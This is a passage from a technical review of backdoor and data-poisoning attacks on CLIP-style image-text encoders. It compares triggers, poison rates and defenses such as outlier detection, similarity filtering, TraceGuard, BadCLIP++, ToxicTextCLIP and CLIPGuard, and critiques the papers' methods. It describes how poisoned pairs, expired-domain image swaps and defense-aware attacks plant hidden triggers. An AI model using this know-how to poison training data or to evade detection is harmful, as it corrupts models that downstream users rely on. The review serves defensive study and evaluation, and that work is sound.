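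The label-consistent attack on the vision transformer (ViT-B/16) was the hardest to detect. It succeeded on only 19% of test images, so the model may not have moved the triggered images far enough to make them outliers. The low success rate can't fully explain the difficulty, because warping succeeded on only 12% and was still easy to detect. Huang and colleagues suggest cleaning the data with a ResNet-50, whatever encoder the final model will have.

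On CC12M, again with a ResNet-50, SLOF's AUC was at least 99.3% for every attack except the label-consistent one, which had an AUC of 89.7%. That attack's backdoor worked on 91.5% of test images, so a weak attack can't explain its lower AUC.

The explanation in terms of clean neighbours is incomplete. If it were complete, detection should get worse once a batch contains more than 16 triggered images, which happens at a poison rate of about 0.8%. But with the patch at a rate of 5%, or about 100 triggered images per batch, the k-distance still had an AUC of 100% and SLOF 99.87%. SLOF's AUC fell to 63% only at a rate of 10%, and raising k to 256 restored it to 99.99%.

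### Removing 10% and training again

To turn the scores into a defense, Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and trained a new ResNet-50 model from scratch:

| Attack | ASR before | ASR after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 16.2% |
| Label-consistent | 95.0% | 0.0% | 17.1% | 16.7% |
| Photo filter | 78.7% | 9.6% | 16.7% | 16.1% |
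| Warping | 83.8% | 0.5% | 16.2% | 16.7% |
| Blended overlay | 75.9% | 0.6% | 16.8% | 15.8% |
| Periodic stripes | 67.3% | 0.2% | 16.3% | 16.4% |
| Three triggers, one target | 79.5% | 0.6% | 16.5% | 16.7% |
| Three triggers, three targets | 74.7% | 15.0% | 16.2% | 16.4% |
| Targeted | 100% | 0.0% | 16.8% | 16.3% |

The photo-filter attack still succeeded 9.6% of the time, even though the detection AUC for it was 99.6%. Either the few remaining poisoned pairs were enough to sustain part of the backdoor, or the filter makes models classify some photographs as bananas even without poisoning. A clean-model baseline would distinguish between these explanations, but it is missing. When Huang and colleagues added unimodal losses to the retraining, the success rate fell to 0.3% for the photo-filter attack and 0.2% for the attack with three targets.

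To catch 95% of the label-consistent poisoned pairs, DAO would have had to flag 11.45% of the clean ones, so removing 10% of the data must have left more than 80 of the roughly 1,600 poisoned pairs in place. Surprisingly, the remaining pairs had no measurable effect. Perhaps they were the ones whose embeddings the trigger had changed least.

Scoring CC3M takes about 15 minutes on four GPUs, but training the model that supplies the embeddings takes about 100 GPU-hours, and training the final model takes about 100 more. A defender can't easily avoid the first training run by downloading a clean model, because the method relies on a model that has learned the trigger. A clean model embeds an image with a faint overlay close to the original, so the image wouldn't be an outlier.

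### Most flagged pairs are clean

Suppose a dataset of 400 million pairs contains 40,000 poisoned ones, a rate of 0.01%. A detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the clean pairs would flag 38,000 poisoned pairs and about 4 million clean ones. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged pairs would be poisoned. In general, if π is the poison rate, r the share of poisoned pairs caught and f the share of clean pairs wrongly flagged, the share of flagged pairs that are poisoned is

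$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

The AUC doesn't depend on π, so it doesn't reflect this problem. Detectors with similar AUCs can also perform very differently. With a ResNet-50, SLOF's AUC was 99.86% for the patch and 97.10% for the label-consistent attack. But to catch 95% of the poisoned pairs, it had to flag 0.25% of the clean pairs for the patch and 11.23% for the label-consistent attack. At the poison rates in those experiments, about 3.7% and 0.6% of the flagged pairs, respectively, would be poisoned.

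These errors may be tolerable because a false alarm removes only one training pair. When Huang and colleagues removed 10% of CC3M, accuracy fell by an average of about 0.3 points. Much of what they removed may have been useless anyway. When they ranked CC3M without any planted poison, they found placeholder pictures near the top with the words "this image is no longer available", still paired with the captions of the lost photographs. However, removing a random 10% might also have lowered accuracy only slightly, and they don't report that comparison.

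False alarms matter more if someone inspects the flagged pairs by hand or treats a flag as evidence of an attack. Checking 4 million pairs at five seconds each would take more than 5,000 hours. An outlier filter may also remove legitimate pictures of rare subjects, and this loss would hardly affect average accuracy on common classes.

Missed pairs can be a more serious problem than false alarms. A filter that catches 95% of 40,000 poisoned pairs leaves 2,000, which may be enough for the attack to succeed. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested this on the text-based ToxicTextCLIP attack. Removing only the poisoned pairs that their filter found, about 91% of the total, reduced the attack's success rate from 81% to 79%. Removing all the poisoned pairs reduced it to 1.6%.

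### The birthday cake

While checking the highest-ranked images in CC3M, Huang and colleagues noticed 798 similar pictures that all had the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". These pictures make up about 0.03% of the dataset, three times the poisoning rate at which a deliberate patch worked on every test image. The researchers suspected that CC3M contained an unintentional backdoor.

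To test this, they started from one of the cake pictures and adjusted a pattern and a mask until images with the pattern had embeddings close to the cake caption's embedding. Penalties kept the mask small and the pattern smooth. On ImageNet photographs, the trigger succeeded 92.38% of the time with the model they had trained on CC3M. They repeated the search on a public ResNet-50 model from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, and reached 98.92%. That model was trained on CC12M, which presumably contains the same or similar pictures.

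A search like this might find an effective pattern for any caption, even in a model without a backdoor. As a control, Huang and colleagues ran it twice on their CC3M model for "a photo of great white shark", and the patterns succeeded only 45.37% and 13.09% of the time. But the shark searches started from random pixels, while the cake search had the advantage of starting from a picture of a cake. If the final pattern still resembled a cake, even a model without a backdoor could reasonably match it to a caption about one. Starting a shark search from a photograph of a shark would be a fairer control. Training a model without the 798 pictures and trying the cake trigger on it would be a more decisive test.

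### Does the caption fit the picture?

A simpler filter drops pairs whose image and caption have dissimilar embeddings. Its success depends on which model computes the similarity.

In the test described earlier, RoCLIP's designers filtered the pairs with the model they were training, after it had spent one epoch on the poisoned data. Even at the lowest poison rate they tried, removing 85% of the poisoned pairs also removed 23.3% of the clean ones, and more than half of the targeted attacks still succeeded. About seven of the 50 poisoned captions per target remained, and as few as three can be enough for an attack to succeed.

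*Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders* filtered a poisoned dataset using a separate CLIP model that had never seen the poison. The dataset had about 160,000 pairs, including 125 that matched pictures of aeroplanes with captions about sheep. The typical cosine similarity between image and caption was 0.25 for clean pairs and about 0.15 for poisoned ones, and the filter removed every pair below 0.20. After a model was fine-tuned on the remaining pairs, a search for sheep returned an aeroplane in the top ten results 1.6% of the time, compared with 93.6% without the filter and 20% for a clean model. Ordinary search worked about as well as before. The paper does not report what share of clean pairs the filter removed.

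### The filters behind LAION and DataComp

The largest public datasets already use this kind of filter. According to *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), the compilers download the images, discard unsuitable ones, compute the similarity of each image and its text with a pretrained CLIP model, and keep the pairs that score well. LAION-400M excluded pairs scoring below 0.3 (*CLIP-CID*, 2024), and LAION-2B excluded those below 0.28 (*Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, 2023). Filtering for LAION-5B kept fewer than 6 billion of about 50 billion pairs. DataComp, a benchmark for comparing filters, starts from 12.8 billion pairs. The baseline dataset, DataComp-1B, combines a CLIP filter with a selection of images based on ImageNet (*Data Filtering Networks*, 2023).

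The compilers chose these filters to improve data quality, and no published experiment appears to have tested them against planted poison at that scale. The closest test is by Li and colleagues, who applied a similarity filter to much smaller datasets with 19 different attacks. They compared it with the detector of Huang and colleagues and with TraceGuard, their own method. These are the shares of poisoned pairs that each removed for five of the attacks:

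| Attack | Similarity filter | Huang and colleagues' detector | TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 97.4% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Targeted | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 93.7% | 0% | 91.3% |
| *BadCLIP++* | 26.3% | 6.3% | 100% |
| C² Attack | 1.1% | 4.4% | 99.6% |

(Each method removed about 5% of the clean pairs or fewer. The first four attacks used 100,000 pairs from CC3M. C² Attack, which manipulates concepts instead of adding a patch, used CIFAR-10.)

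The similarity filter caught attacks that pair images with unrelated captions. But it removed a smaller share of C² Attack's poisoned pairs than of clean pairs, which slightly raised the poison rate. LAION's stricter thresholds would probably catch more mismatched pairs, but they might raise the poison rate further when poisoned pairs match unusually well. Label-consistent attacks can also pass the filter easily because their captions are correct. When Li and colleagues tested one on models that write text about images, the filter removed only 7.6% of the poisoned pairs. Their results for the original *BadCLIP* conflict. The filter caught 97.7% of its poisoned pairs in the main comparison, but in a separate measurement, similarity could identify only 2% while flagging 5% of clean pairs.

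Huang and colleagues' detector removed 4.8% of the patched pairs and 4.95% of the clean ones, which is no better than chance, and in two cases it removed nothing. This is hard to reconcile with the AUC of 99.86% they reported for the patch. A model trained on only 100,000 pairs may not have learned the triggers well enough for the poisoned images to be outliers. The settings may also have been poorly suited to the small datasets.

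TraceGuard uses a pretrained CLIP model instead of training one on the suspect data. For each image, it finds the ten nearest images and checks whether their captions resemble that image's caption. A photo of a parked car with a caption about a banana stands out because the neighbouring images have captions about cars. TraceGuard also makes the same comparison starting from the captions, and looks for phrases that recur among suspicious pairs. It then combines several rankings to decide how much to remove.

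TraceGuard's high detection rates are fragile. It caught 100% of the *BadCLIP++* pairs with one version of the pretrained CLIP model but only 1% with another. When Li and colleagues varied the poison rate of that attack, TraceGuard caught none of the poisoned pairs at any tested rate below 5%, even though the main experiment used a rate of about 0.3%. It also removed 5% to 10% of the pairs from single unpoisoned datasets and 20% from an unpoisoned mixture of several. In the mixture, it removed 41% of the CC3M pairs but only 6% of those from the COCO validation set, so whether it removes a clean pair can depend heavily on the pair's source.

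Filtering a dataset before its release can't stop someone from later buying an expired domain and replacing its images. To protect against that attack, users have to run the filter again on the images they download.

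## Which attacks are strongest, and do they survive the defenses?

The patch is the most reliable of the standard triggers. It was the only backdoor that worked on more than 95% of test images in all four sets of experiments by Huang and colleagues, usually with a tenth as many poisoned pairs as the others. BadCLIP++ has the best published results against defenses that fine-tune the model, but those results depend on the attacker also controlling the training.

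### The standard triggers without a defense

The next table gives zero-shot success rates on ImageNet for models pretrained on poisoned data. RedCaps is a dataset of image-caption pairs from Reddit, and BLTO is a trigger produced by an image generator.

| Attack | Poison rate | CC3M, ResNet-50 | CC3M, ViT-B/16 | CC12M, ResNet-50 | RedCaps, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.01% (0.1% for ViT) | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 96.9% |
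| Label-consistent | 0.07% | 95.0% | 19.0% | 91.5% | 94.9% |
| Photo filter | 0.1% | 78.7% | 41.4% | 99.3% | 85.4% |
| Warping | 0.1% | 83.8% | 12.2% | 92.3% | 35.8% |
| Blended overlay | 0.1% | 75.9% | 95.8% | 96.0% | 98.3% |
| Periodic stripes | 0.1% | 67.3% | 82.9% | 61.7% | 97.9% |
| BLTO | 0.1% | 98.3% | 13.2% | not tested | not tested |

The attacks ranked below the patch change order from column to column. From CC12M to RedCaps, periodic stripes rose from last to second, while warping fell from 92.3% to 35.8%. Each figure appears to come from one trained model, so some of these changes may be due to chance. The BLTO result for the vision transformer is especially doubtful because that model's clean accuracy was only 6.4%, compared with about 15% for the others.

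Attack success also depends on the encoder. On CC3M, warping worked on 84% of images with the ResNet-50 and 12% with the vision transformer, while the overlay worked on 76% and 96%, respectively. Apart from the BLTO model, the encoders had similar clean accuracy, so a generally weaker model can't be the reason. Perhaps vision transformers learn large shapes, such as the Hello Kitty overlay, more easily than fine distortions. The random-noise overlay of Singh and colleagues also worked much better with a ResNet-50, which fits this idea. But their overlay of one-pixel stripes worked on nearly every image with a vision transformer, so fine detail alone can't be the obstacle.

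### The lowest working rate or the same rate?

Huang and colleagues found the rates in the table through a coarse search for the lowest poison rate at which each trigger worked well. These rates are rough estimates of how many pairs an attacker needs. Testing every trigger at the same rate shows which is most effective for an attacker who can poison a given number of pairs.

Ranking attacks by the poison rate they need can give a different order from ranking them by their success at a fixed rate. Suppose trigger A succeeds 70% of the time at a poison rate of 0.01% and 80% at 0.1%, while trigger B succeeds 5% and 99% of the time at those rates. If a 60% success rate counts as working, A needs a tenth as many poisoned pairs as B, but B is the stronger attack at 0.1%.

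The lowest poison rate a search finds also depends on the success rate it requires. Periodic stripes passed with a 67.3% success rate on CC3M. If the researchers had required 90%, the stripes, the overlay, warping and the photo filter would all have needed a poison rate above 0.1% with the ResNet-50. A search that trains one model per rate may also stop at a low rate where the attack succeeded by chance. Comparisons at a single poison rate can fail to separate the triggers, because most score near 100% if the rate is too high or near 0% if it is too low.

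For the vision transformer, every backdoor except the label-consistent one used a 0.1% poison rate, so those results can be compared at the same rate. The patch and the overlay did best. For the ResNet-50, the table shows that the patch needs fewer poisoned pairs than the other triggers, but not which trigger would succeed most often at 0.1%. Plotting success against poison count for each trigger would show both, but it would require training many more models.

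### Attacks designed to survive

Three newer attacks aim to be harder to detect or remove than the standard triggers, but they assume different attackers.

| Attack | What the attacker has | When the poison enters | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP (CVPR 2024) | The clean model's weights and the fine-tuning data | Fine-tuning, 0.3% | Zero-shot ASR |
| ToxicTextCLIP (NeurIPS 2025) | The ability to add pairs, with no knowledge of the victim's model | Pretraining on a million pairs | ASR on 24 images, and Hit@k for text triggers |
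| BadCLIP++ (2026) | The same as BadCLIP, plus control of training in the full version | Fine-tuning, 0.3% | Zero-shot ASR |

Liang and colleagues tested both BadCLIP attacks on OpenAI's ResNet-50, so the 0.3% applies only to the fine-tuning data. These are the success rates after eight defenses, with an ordinary patch for comparison:

| Defense | Patch | BadCLIP | BadCLIP++ | Clean accuracy (BadCLIP++) |
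|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 98.8% | 99.99% | 58.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data | 64.5% | 92.5% | 99.99% | 54.1% |
| CleanCLIP | 17.1% | 89.6% | 99.98% | 54.5% |
| CleanerCLIP | 38.8% | 1.6% | 96.3% | 53.2% |
| TSC (two-stage retraining) | 93.9% | 96.6% | 99.99% | 55.5% |
| ABL | 96.6% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 45.6% |
| UBT (unlearning suspicious pairs) | 0.0% | 0.02% | 98.7% | 57.2% |
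| RoCLIP | 91.1% | 90.1% | 97.1% | 57.0% |
| SafeCLIP | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 15.2% |

The original BadCLIP survives CleanCLIP, but CleanerCLIP and UBT remove it almost completely. BadCLIP++ survives every defense except SafeCLIP, which was designed for pretraining and here leaves the model with little accuracy.

The BadCLIP++ abstract gives a success rate above 99.90% under nineteen defenses, but the paper reports success rates for only eight of them, and four of those rates exceed 99.90%. The other eleven try to detect poisoned models, training pairs or test images, so they have no comparable success rate. PAR is not among the nineteen.

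### How much depends on controlling the training?

The full BadCLIP++ attack adds terms to the training loss, which someone who only supplies data can't do. Without these terms, Liang and colleagues report a success rate of 98.92% before any defense, nearly as high as with them. After CleanCLIP, the rate was 81.13% without the terms and 99.98% with them, compared with 89.60% for the original BadCLIP. Nearly all the improvement in resistance to CleanCLIP therefore comes from controlling the training, so the full attack fits an attacker who uploads a tampered model better than one who plants image-text pairs on the web.

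Even without the extra terms, the attacker uses a copy of the model to design the trigger. To test whether such a trigger works on different models, the researchers designed it on the ResNet-50 and used it to poison other models, leaving out the special loss terms. With linear probes, it succeeded 98.74% of the time on a CLIP vision transformer and between 77% and 86% on three other image-text models, so an attacker may not need the victim's exact model. However, these models were poisoned through fine-tuning after they had already been trained, and the comparison omits the same trigger's success rate on clean models.

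The paper also has a theoretical argument for why the backdoor persists. Let $g_{\text{bd}}$ be the gradient of the backdoor loss, $g_{\text{ft}}$ the gradient of the clean fine-tuning loss, η the learning rate and κ a bound on the curvature of the backdoor loss. After one step of clean fine-tuning, the backdoor loss changes by at most

$$-\eta\, g_{\text{bd}}\cdot g_{\text{ft}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\kappa\eta^2 \lVert g_{\text{ft}}\rVert^2$$

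If the two gradients point in similar directions, the first term is negative, and a small clean step can even strengthen the backdoor. But the second term grows with the square of the learning rate. The guarantee holds only if

$$\eta \le \frac{2\, g_{\text{bd}}\cdot g_{\text{ft}}}{\kappa \lVert g_{\text{ft}}\rVert^2}$$

and only while the weights stay in a region around the poisoned model where the assumptions hold. A defender can choose larger steps. Liang and colleagues ran CleanCLIP at a learning rate of 0.0000045, less than half its default, although higher rates had made it far more effective against the striped patch of Singh and colleagues. The cleaning of BadCLIP++ was not negligible, since it cost 4.5 points of accuracy, but a test at several learning rates, and one with PAR, would be much stronger evidence that the backdoor can't be removed.

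### Can detectors find BadCLIP++?

The evidence that BadCLIP++ evades detection is weaker than the paper suggests. PSBD, a filter for training data, flagged only 0.3% of the poisoned pairs but 50.4% of the clean ones. PSBD failed as a filter, but its score still separated nearly all the poisoned pairs from about half of the clean ones, in the opposite direction from the one intended. The paper also reports that the outlier detector of Huang and colleagues caught 68.38% of the poisoned pairs, but not what share of clean pairs it flagged. That detector would be useful if it flagged 1% of clean pairs and nearly worthless if it flagged 60%.

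The results for detectors that inspect test images are even harder to interpret. Liang and colleagues measured the area under the precision-recall curve on a set in which 30% of the images had a trigger. A perfect detector scores 100%, and random guessing scores about 30%. The lowest possible score is about 16.8%, which a detector gets if it ranks every triggered image as less suspicious than every clean one.

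BDetCLIP, which compares an image with relevant and irrelevant descriptions, had an area under the curve of 17.41% on BadCLIP++. BDetCLIP treats low values as suspicious, so the researchers may have calculated the area with the order reversed. If so, it detected the attack fairly well. The researchers describe lower areas as better detection, but by that rule all five detectors performed better on BadCLIP++ than on any of the other five attacks in the table. That contradicts their conclusion that BadCLIP++ reduces detection to nearly random levels.

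They also tested printed triggers by putting stickers on more than ten kinds of objects, including fruit, crockery and food packages, and photographing them with two phones at various angles and in different light. BadCLIP++ succeeded 65.03% of the time, an ordinary patch 17.86% and the original BadCLIP 0%. The target was "banana" and some of the objects were fruit, so success rates for the same objects without stickers would have been a useful baseline. Still, the other attacks did much worse on the same kinds of objects.

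### Poisoned text

The attacker in *ToxicTextCLIP* has much less power. They can publish image-caption pairs but don't know the victim's model, can't influence its training, and can't be sure that anyone will collect the pairs. For targeted poisoning, the experiment used 24 images with 35 captions each, or 840 pairs in a million. The comparison was a simpler attack that takes existing captions about the target class.

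| Defense (CC3M) | Simpler attack | ToxicTextCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| RoCLIP | 8 of 24 | 17 of 24 |
| CleanCLIP | 11 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| SafeCLIP | 6 of 24 | 64.17% |

(The paper gives percentages, converted here into counts where they match a whole number of images.)

Each defense reduced the number of successful attacks by about the same amount for both methods, by seven and six with RoCLIP and by four and five with CleanCLIP. Much of *ToxicTextCLIP*'s advantage after a defense therefore existed before the defense was applied. The better captions make the attack stronger, but the results don't clearly show that they help it evade these defenses.

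The text backdoors are triggered by a word or a sentence added to a search query. On CC3M, the sentence trigger had a Hit@1 of 98.68% without a defense, 91.15% with RoCLIP, 86.63% with CleanCLIP and 60.96% with SafeCLIP. The word trigger's Hit@1 fell more with two of the defenses, from 92.66% to 48.21% with RoCLIP and 29.72% with SafeCLIP. CleanCLIP hardly affected it (90.66%), perhaps because its clean captions never contain the trigger.

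The paper doesn't give the clean accuracy of the defended models, so readers can't judge whether a stricter setting of the same defense would have stopped more attacks without lowering clean accuracy too much. The victim models also trained for only ten epochs, compared with 24 to 64 in most of the pretraining studies on image triggers.

### Attackers who know the defense

An attack that happens to get past a defense may succeed more often if the attacker designs it with that defense in mind. In a demanding test, the attacker therefore knows how the defense works and can search for the most effective attack against it.

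Huang and colleagues tried this for their outlier detector. They gave the attacker control of training and added the outlier score of the poisoned images to the loss:

$$L + \text{SLOF}(u(x \oplus \text{trigger}))$$

The detector's AUC for a patch at a poison rate of 0.01% rose from 99.86% to 100%, even though training should have made the triggered images look less like outliers. The researchers explain that the attacker can lower an image's score only relative to particular neighbours, while the detector compares each image with a new random sample. They conclude that an attacker would have to consider every possible neighbourhood, which is infeasible.

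This attacker has more access than any real data poisoner, as they acknowledge, but the attack was weak. It was meant to lower a score but left the images easier to detect, so it probably failed to optimize its own objective. At 0.01%, only about one batch of 1,024 in ten contains a poisoned image, so the added term had no effect in most training steps. An attacker also doesn't need to consider every neighbourhood, since models routinely learn from random samples to do well on new ones. Giving the term more weight, or including poisoned images in every batch, would have made the test more demanding.

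The harder test of RoCLIP described earlier gave the attacker up to 10,000 captions per image. That increases the amount of poison but doesn't exploit how the defense works. An attacker who knows that RoCLIP pairs images with their nearest captions could choose a target that resembles the subject, such as another breed for a photograph of a dog, because the nearest caption might then already name the target. But the attacker would gain less, since the model might make that mistake anyway.

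SafeCLIP has a weakness that an attacker could exploit just by choosing a suitable standard trigger. On CC3M, its sorting was close to guessing (50%) against some triggers. On two other datasets, Huang and colleagues found that it could do much worse, often ranking poisoned pairs as safer than clean ones:

| Attack | CC3M | CC12M | RedCaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 83% | 89% | 78% |
| Warping | 86% | 88% | 77% |
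| Blended overlay | 57% | 30% | 36% |
| Label-consistent | 47% | 41% | 45% |
| Photo filter | 46% | 26% | 6% |

On RedCaps, SafeCLIP ranked a pair with the photo filter as safer than a clean pair 94% of the time, probably because the model had already learned to match the filter to the attacker's captions before the sorting. SafeCLIP would therefore put a larger share of the poisoned pairs than of the clean ones into its safe set. The researchers ran SafeCLIP's full training only on CC3M, so the attack's final success rate on RedCaps is unknown. But the sorting results suggest that testing with patches alone would greatly overestimate SafeCLIP's protection.

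### CLIPGuard and the problem of rankings

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*, propose a defense called CLIPGuard that leaves the model unchanged and cleans each test image instead. It needs only the model's embeddings, so it could protect users who access a model through an online service. It works in four steps:

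1. Divide the image into a grid, cover one cell at a time, and measure how far the embedding moves.
2. Outline the objects or regions in the most sensitive cells with a segmentation model.
3. Fill in each region with plausible background, and measure how far this moves the embedding and how much it lowers the similarity to the classes the model had ranked highest.
4. If a weighted sum of the two changes exceeds a threshold, treat the region as a trigger and keep the filled-in version.

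The method may also remove real content, such as a dog's head, because that region can strongly affect the embedding too. This could be why average accuracy on the ten-class STL-10 dataset fell from 90.0% to 84.0%. With the recommended grid, cleaning takes 0.16 seconds per image on STL-10 and about a second on larger images.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy compared CLIPGuard with other defenses, including ABD, which fine-tunes the model using adversarial examples. These are the success rates on STL-10:

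| Attack | None | CleanCLIP | CleanerCLIP | PAR | ABD | CLIPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 98.2% | 16.9% | 18.5% | 25.3% | 13.7% | 2.9% |
| Blended overlay | 97.3% | 31.2% | 22.7% | 18.4% | 23.1% | 6.2% |
| Physical object | 99.5% | 72.8% | 30.9% | 57.6% | 22.0% | 2.7% |
| Label-consistent | 98.7% | 79.0% | 24.8% | 41.3% | 35.2% | 1.1% |
| Average | 98.4% | 50.5% | 24.2% | 35.7% | 23.5% | 3.2% |

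They fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 encoder with triggers on 10% of the training images, at least 20 times the rates in the other fine-tuning experiments discussed so far. When they repeated the physical attack at several rates on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, the ranking of the defenses changed with the rate. At 5%, CleanCLIP did slightly better than PAR, leaving the attack with a success rate of 31.3% compared with 35.2%. At 10%, CleanCLIP did much worse, leaving 62.3% compared with 42.4%. Neither comparison is a good guide to results at 0.3%, let alone 0.01%.

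The choice of attacks also affects the averages. A second comparison includes SCAM, which exploits CLIP's ability to read text by placing misleading words on the image. SCAM requires no poisoning, so fine-tuning has no backdoor to remove. On STL-10, CleanerCLIP's average over BadCLIP, SCAM and TrojVQA (a backdoor first developed for models that answer questions about images) was 33.6%, but it would be 17.8% without SCAM.

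Some of the numbers are doubtful. BadCLIP's success rate is 19.87% after CleanerCLIP and 30.40% after PAR on both STL-10 and Imagenette, and two datasets are unlikely to agree to the second decimal place for both defenses. Undefended accuracy on Imagenette is only 56% to 62%, which is low for ten classes that are easy to distinguish but typical of CLIP on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. BadCLIP's undefended accuracy of 58.60% and success rate of 98.80% almost exactly match the results of Liang and colleagues for a ResNet-50 on the full ImageNet. Some figures may therefore come from other experiments. CLIPGuard's success against the blended overlay is also surprising, because that trigger covers the whole image and filling in a few regions should leave most of it in place.

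The ordinary patch shows how much rankings vary between papers. All these models were poisoned through fine-tuning:

| Study | Encoder | Poison rate | CleanCLIP | CleanerCLIP | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 0.5% | 14.5% | not tested | 6.3% |
| Singh and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | 0.5% | 6.4% | not tested | 0.1% |
| Liang and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 0.3% | 17.1% | 38.8% | not tested |
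| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, STL-10 | ViT-B/16 | 10% | 16.9% | 18.5% | 25.3% |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, Imagenette | ViT-B/16 | 10% | 9.1% | 7.2% | 11.6% |

PAR did better than CleanCLIP in experiments by PAR's designers, but worse in both later experiments. CleanerCLIP did much worse than CleanCLIP against the patch on the ResNet-50, but slightly better on Imagenette.

Each of these papers proposes a method, and that method does best overall in its own comparisons. This can happen without dishonesty, because researchers know how to tune their own method and tend to choose attacks that expose the weakness it was meant to fix. They often run competing methods with settings from other papers, even when the model, the data and the poison rate have changed. This matters a lot for fine-tuning defenses because they are so sensitive to the learning rate. On STL-10 with the patch trigger, PAR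 left the model with lower accuracy and a higher attack success rate than CleanerCLIP did, which could mean that PAR is a worse method or that its settings suited this model badly. Tuning every defense to the same loss of clean accuracy, without using the trigger, would help distinguish these explanations.

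## Do experiments on a few million pairs predict results at web scale?

Experiments on a few million pairs do not yet show how many poisoned pairs it would take to plant a backdoor in a dataset of hundreds of millions. If 300 poisoned pairs are enough in CC3M, the same 300 might work as well in a dataset of 400 million, or might have no effect. Most published scaling tests are compatible with both outcomes.

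### Rate or count?

Under the rate hypothesis, an attack's success depends only on the fraction of pairs that are poisoned. Poisoning 300 pairs out of 400 million gives a rate of 0.000075%, equivalent to two or three pairs in CC3M, so a patch backdoor would almost certainly fail. Under the count hypothesis, success depends only on the number of poisoned pairs, so 300 should work as well as they did in CC3M, where the patch succeeded 50% of the time for Carlini and Terzis and 98.1% of the time for Bansal and colleagues.

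The truth could also lie in between. Suppose the number of poisoned pairs an attacker needs grows in proportion to $N^\alpha$, where α is 0 under the count hypothesis and 1 under the rate hypothesis. If 300 pairs are enough among 3 million, these are the numbers for 400 million:

| α | Poisoned pairs needed among 400 million |
|---|---|
| 0 (count) | 300 |
| 0.25 | about 1,000 |
| 0.5 | about 3,500 |
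| 1 (rate) | 40,000 |

The difference matters most to an attacker who buys expired domains and can't change the captions, because 300 images with suitable captions are much easier to find than 40,000.

### Adding clean data to a fixed number of poisoned pairs

Carlini and Terzis tested the count hypothesis by fixing the number of poisoned pairs and varying the size of the dataset. With 300 poisoned pairs, the backdoor was equally strong in datasets of 50,000 to 3 million pairs, although the poison rate fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 poisoned pairs, it stayed strong up to about a million pairs and weakened at two and three million.

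A simple version of the rate hypothesis explains both results, including the one for 300 pairs, which seems to support the count hypothesis. All the datasets with a strong backdoor had a poison rate of at least 0.0075%, and the two with a weaker one had rates of 0.00375% and 0.0025%. If backdoors weaken below a rate somewhere between 0.00375% and 0.0075%, then 300 poisoned pairs would also start to fail, but only in a dataset of 4 to 8 million pairs, and the experiment stopped at 3 million. Carlini and Terzis shrank CC3M instead of using a bigger dataset because larger runs were too expensive. Their conclusion that scaling up doesn't prevent the attack therefore goes beyond what they tested.

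They also measured the backdoor's strength with the z-score, which does not depend on the attacker's class. A model trained on 50,000 pairs may learn the patch easily and still be too poor at matching images with class names for the attack to succeed.

Bansal and colleagues did measure zero-shot success. They planted 1,500 patched pairs in datasets of three sizes, and then cleaned the models with CleanCLIP:

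| Pairs in the dataset | Poison rate | ASR before cleaning | ASR after CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.3% | 99.73% | 24.66% |
| 1.5 million | 0.1% | 98.85% | 10.91% |
| 3 million | 0.05% | 99.94% | 7.7% |

The success rates before cleaning can't distinguish between the hypotheses, because both predict rates near 100% at these poison rates. Even the lowest poison rate here is 20 times 0.0025%, a rate at which the same kind of patch had already worked on 95% of images.

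The attack success rates after cleaning are more informative, though the drop from 24.66% to 7.7% is probably exaggerated because the two figures seem to come from different weights on the unimodal loss. The 7.7% matches another experiment in the paper that used a weight of 8. According to the text, the 24.66% came from a weight of 1, and raising the weight to 8 reduced it to 14%. If the weight was 8 in both cases, a sixfold increase in clean data roughly halved the success rate, from 14% to 7.7%. Using a fifth as many poisons in the 3-million-pair dataset also roughly halved it, from 7.7% to 3.66%.

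This suggests that the poison rate affects how hard a backdoor is to remove, even when it doesn't change the success rate before cleaning. However, each figure comes from one model, and the model trained on 500,000 pairs presumably also had a sixth as many training steps.

### Keeping the rate fixed

The opposite test keeps the poison rate constant, so that the poison count grows with the dataset. Yang and colleagues (2024) did this in the undefended runs that they used as baselines for SafeCLIP. They poisoned 0.05% of each dataset with a patch and 0.15% with each of the other triggers:

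| Dataset | Pairs | Patched pairs | Patch ASR | Pairs with another trigger | Overlay ASR | Warping ASR | Label-consistent ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Genome | about 108,000 | 54 | 1.3% | 162 | 90.3% | 18.6% | 28.6% |
| MSCOCO | 80,000 | 40 | 31.0% | 120 | 95.3% | 7.6% | 71.6% |
| Part of CC3M | 1 million | 500 | 100% | 1,500 | 99.3% | 96.3% | 71.0% |
| CC3M | 3 million | 1,500 | 100% | 4,500 | 100% | 96% | 58.3% |

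(The paper gives 10,877 images for Visual Genome, which would mean only five patched pairs. This is probably a misprint, because the dataset's 5.4 million region descriptions would then come to nearly 500 per image.)

The patch's success rate ranged from 1.3% to 100% across the four datasets, so its success depends on more than the poison rate. Warping shows a similar jump between the small and large datasets. The overlay worked on at least 90% of images in every dataset, and the label-consistent attack did no better with 4,500 poisoned pairs than with 120.

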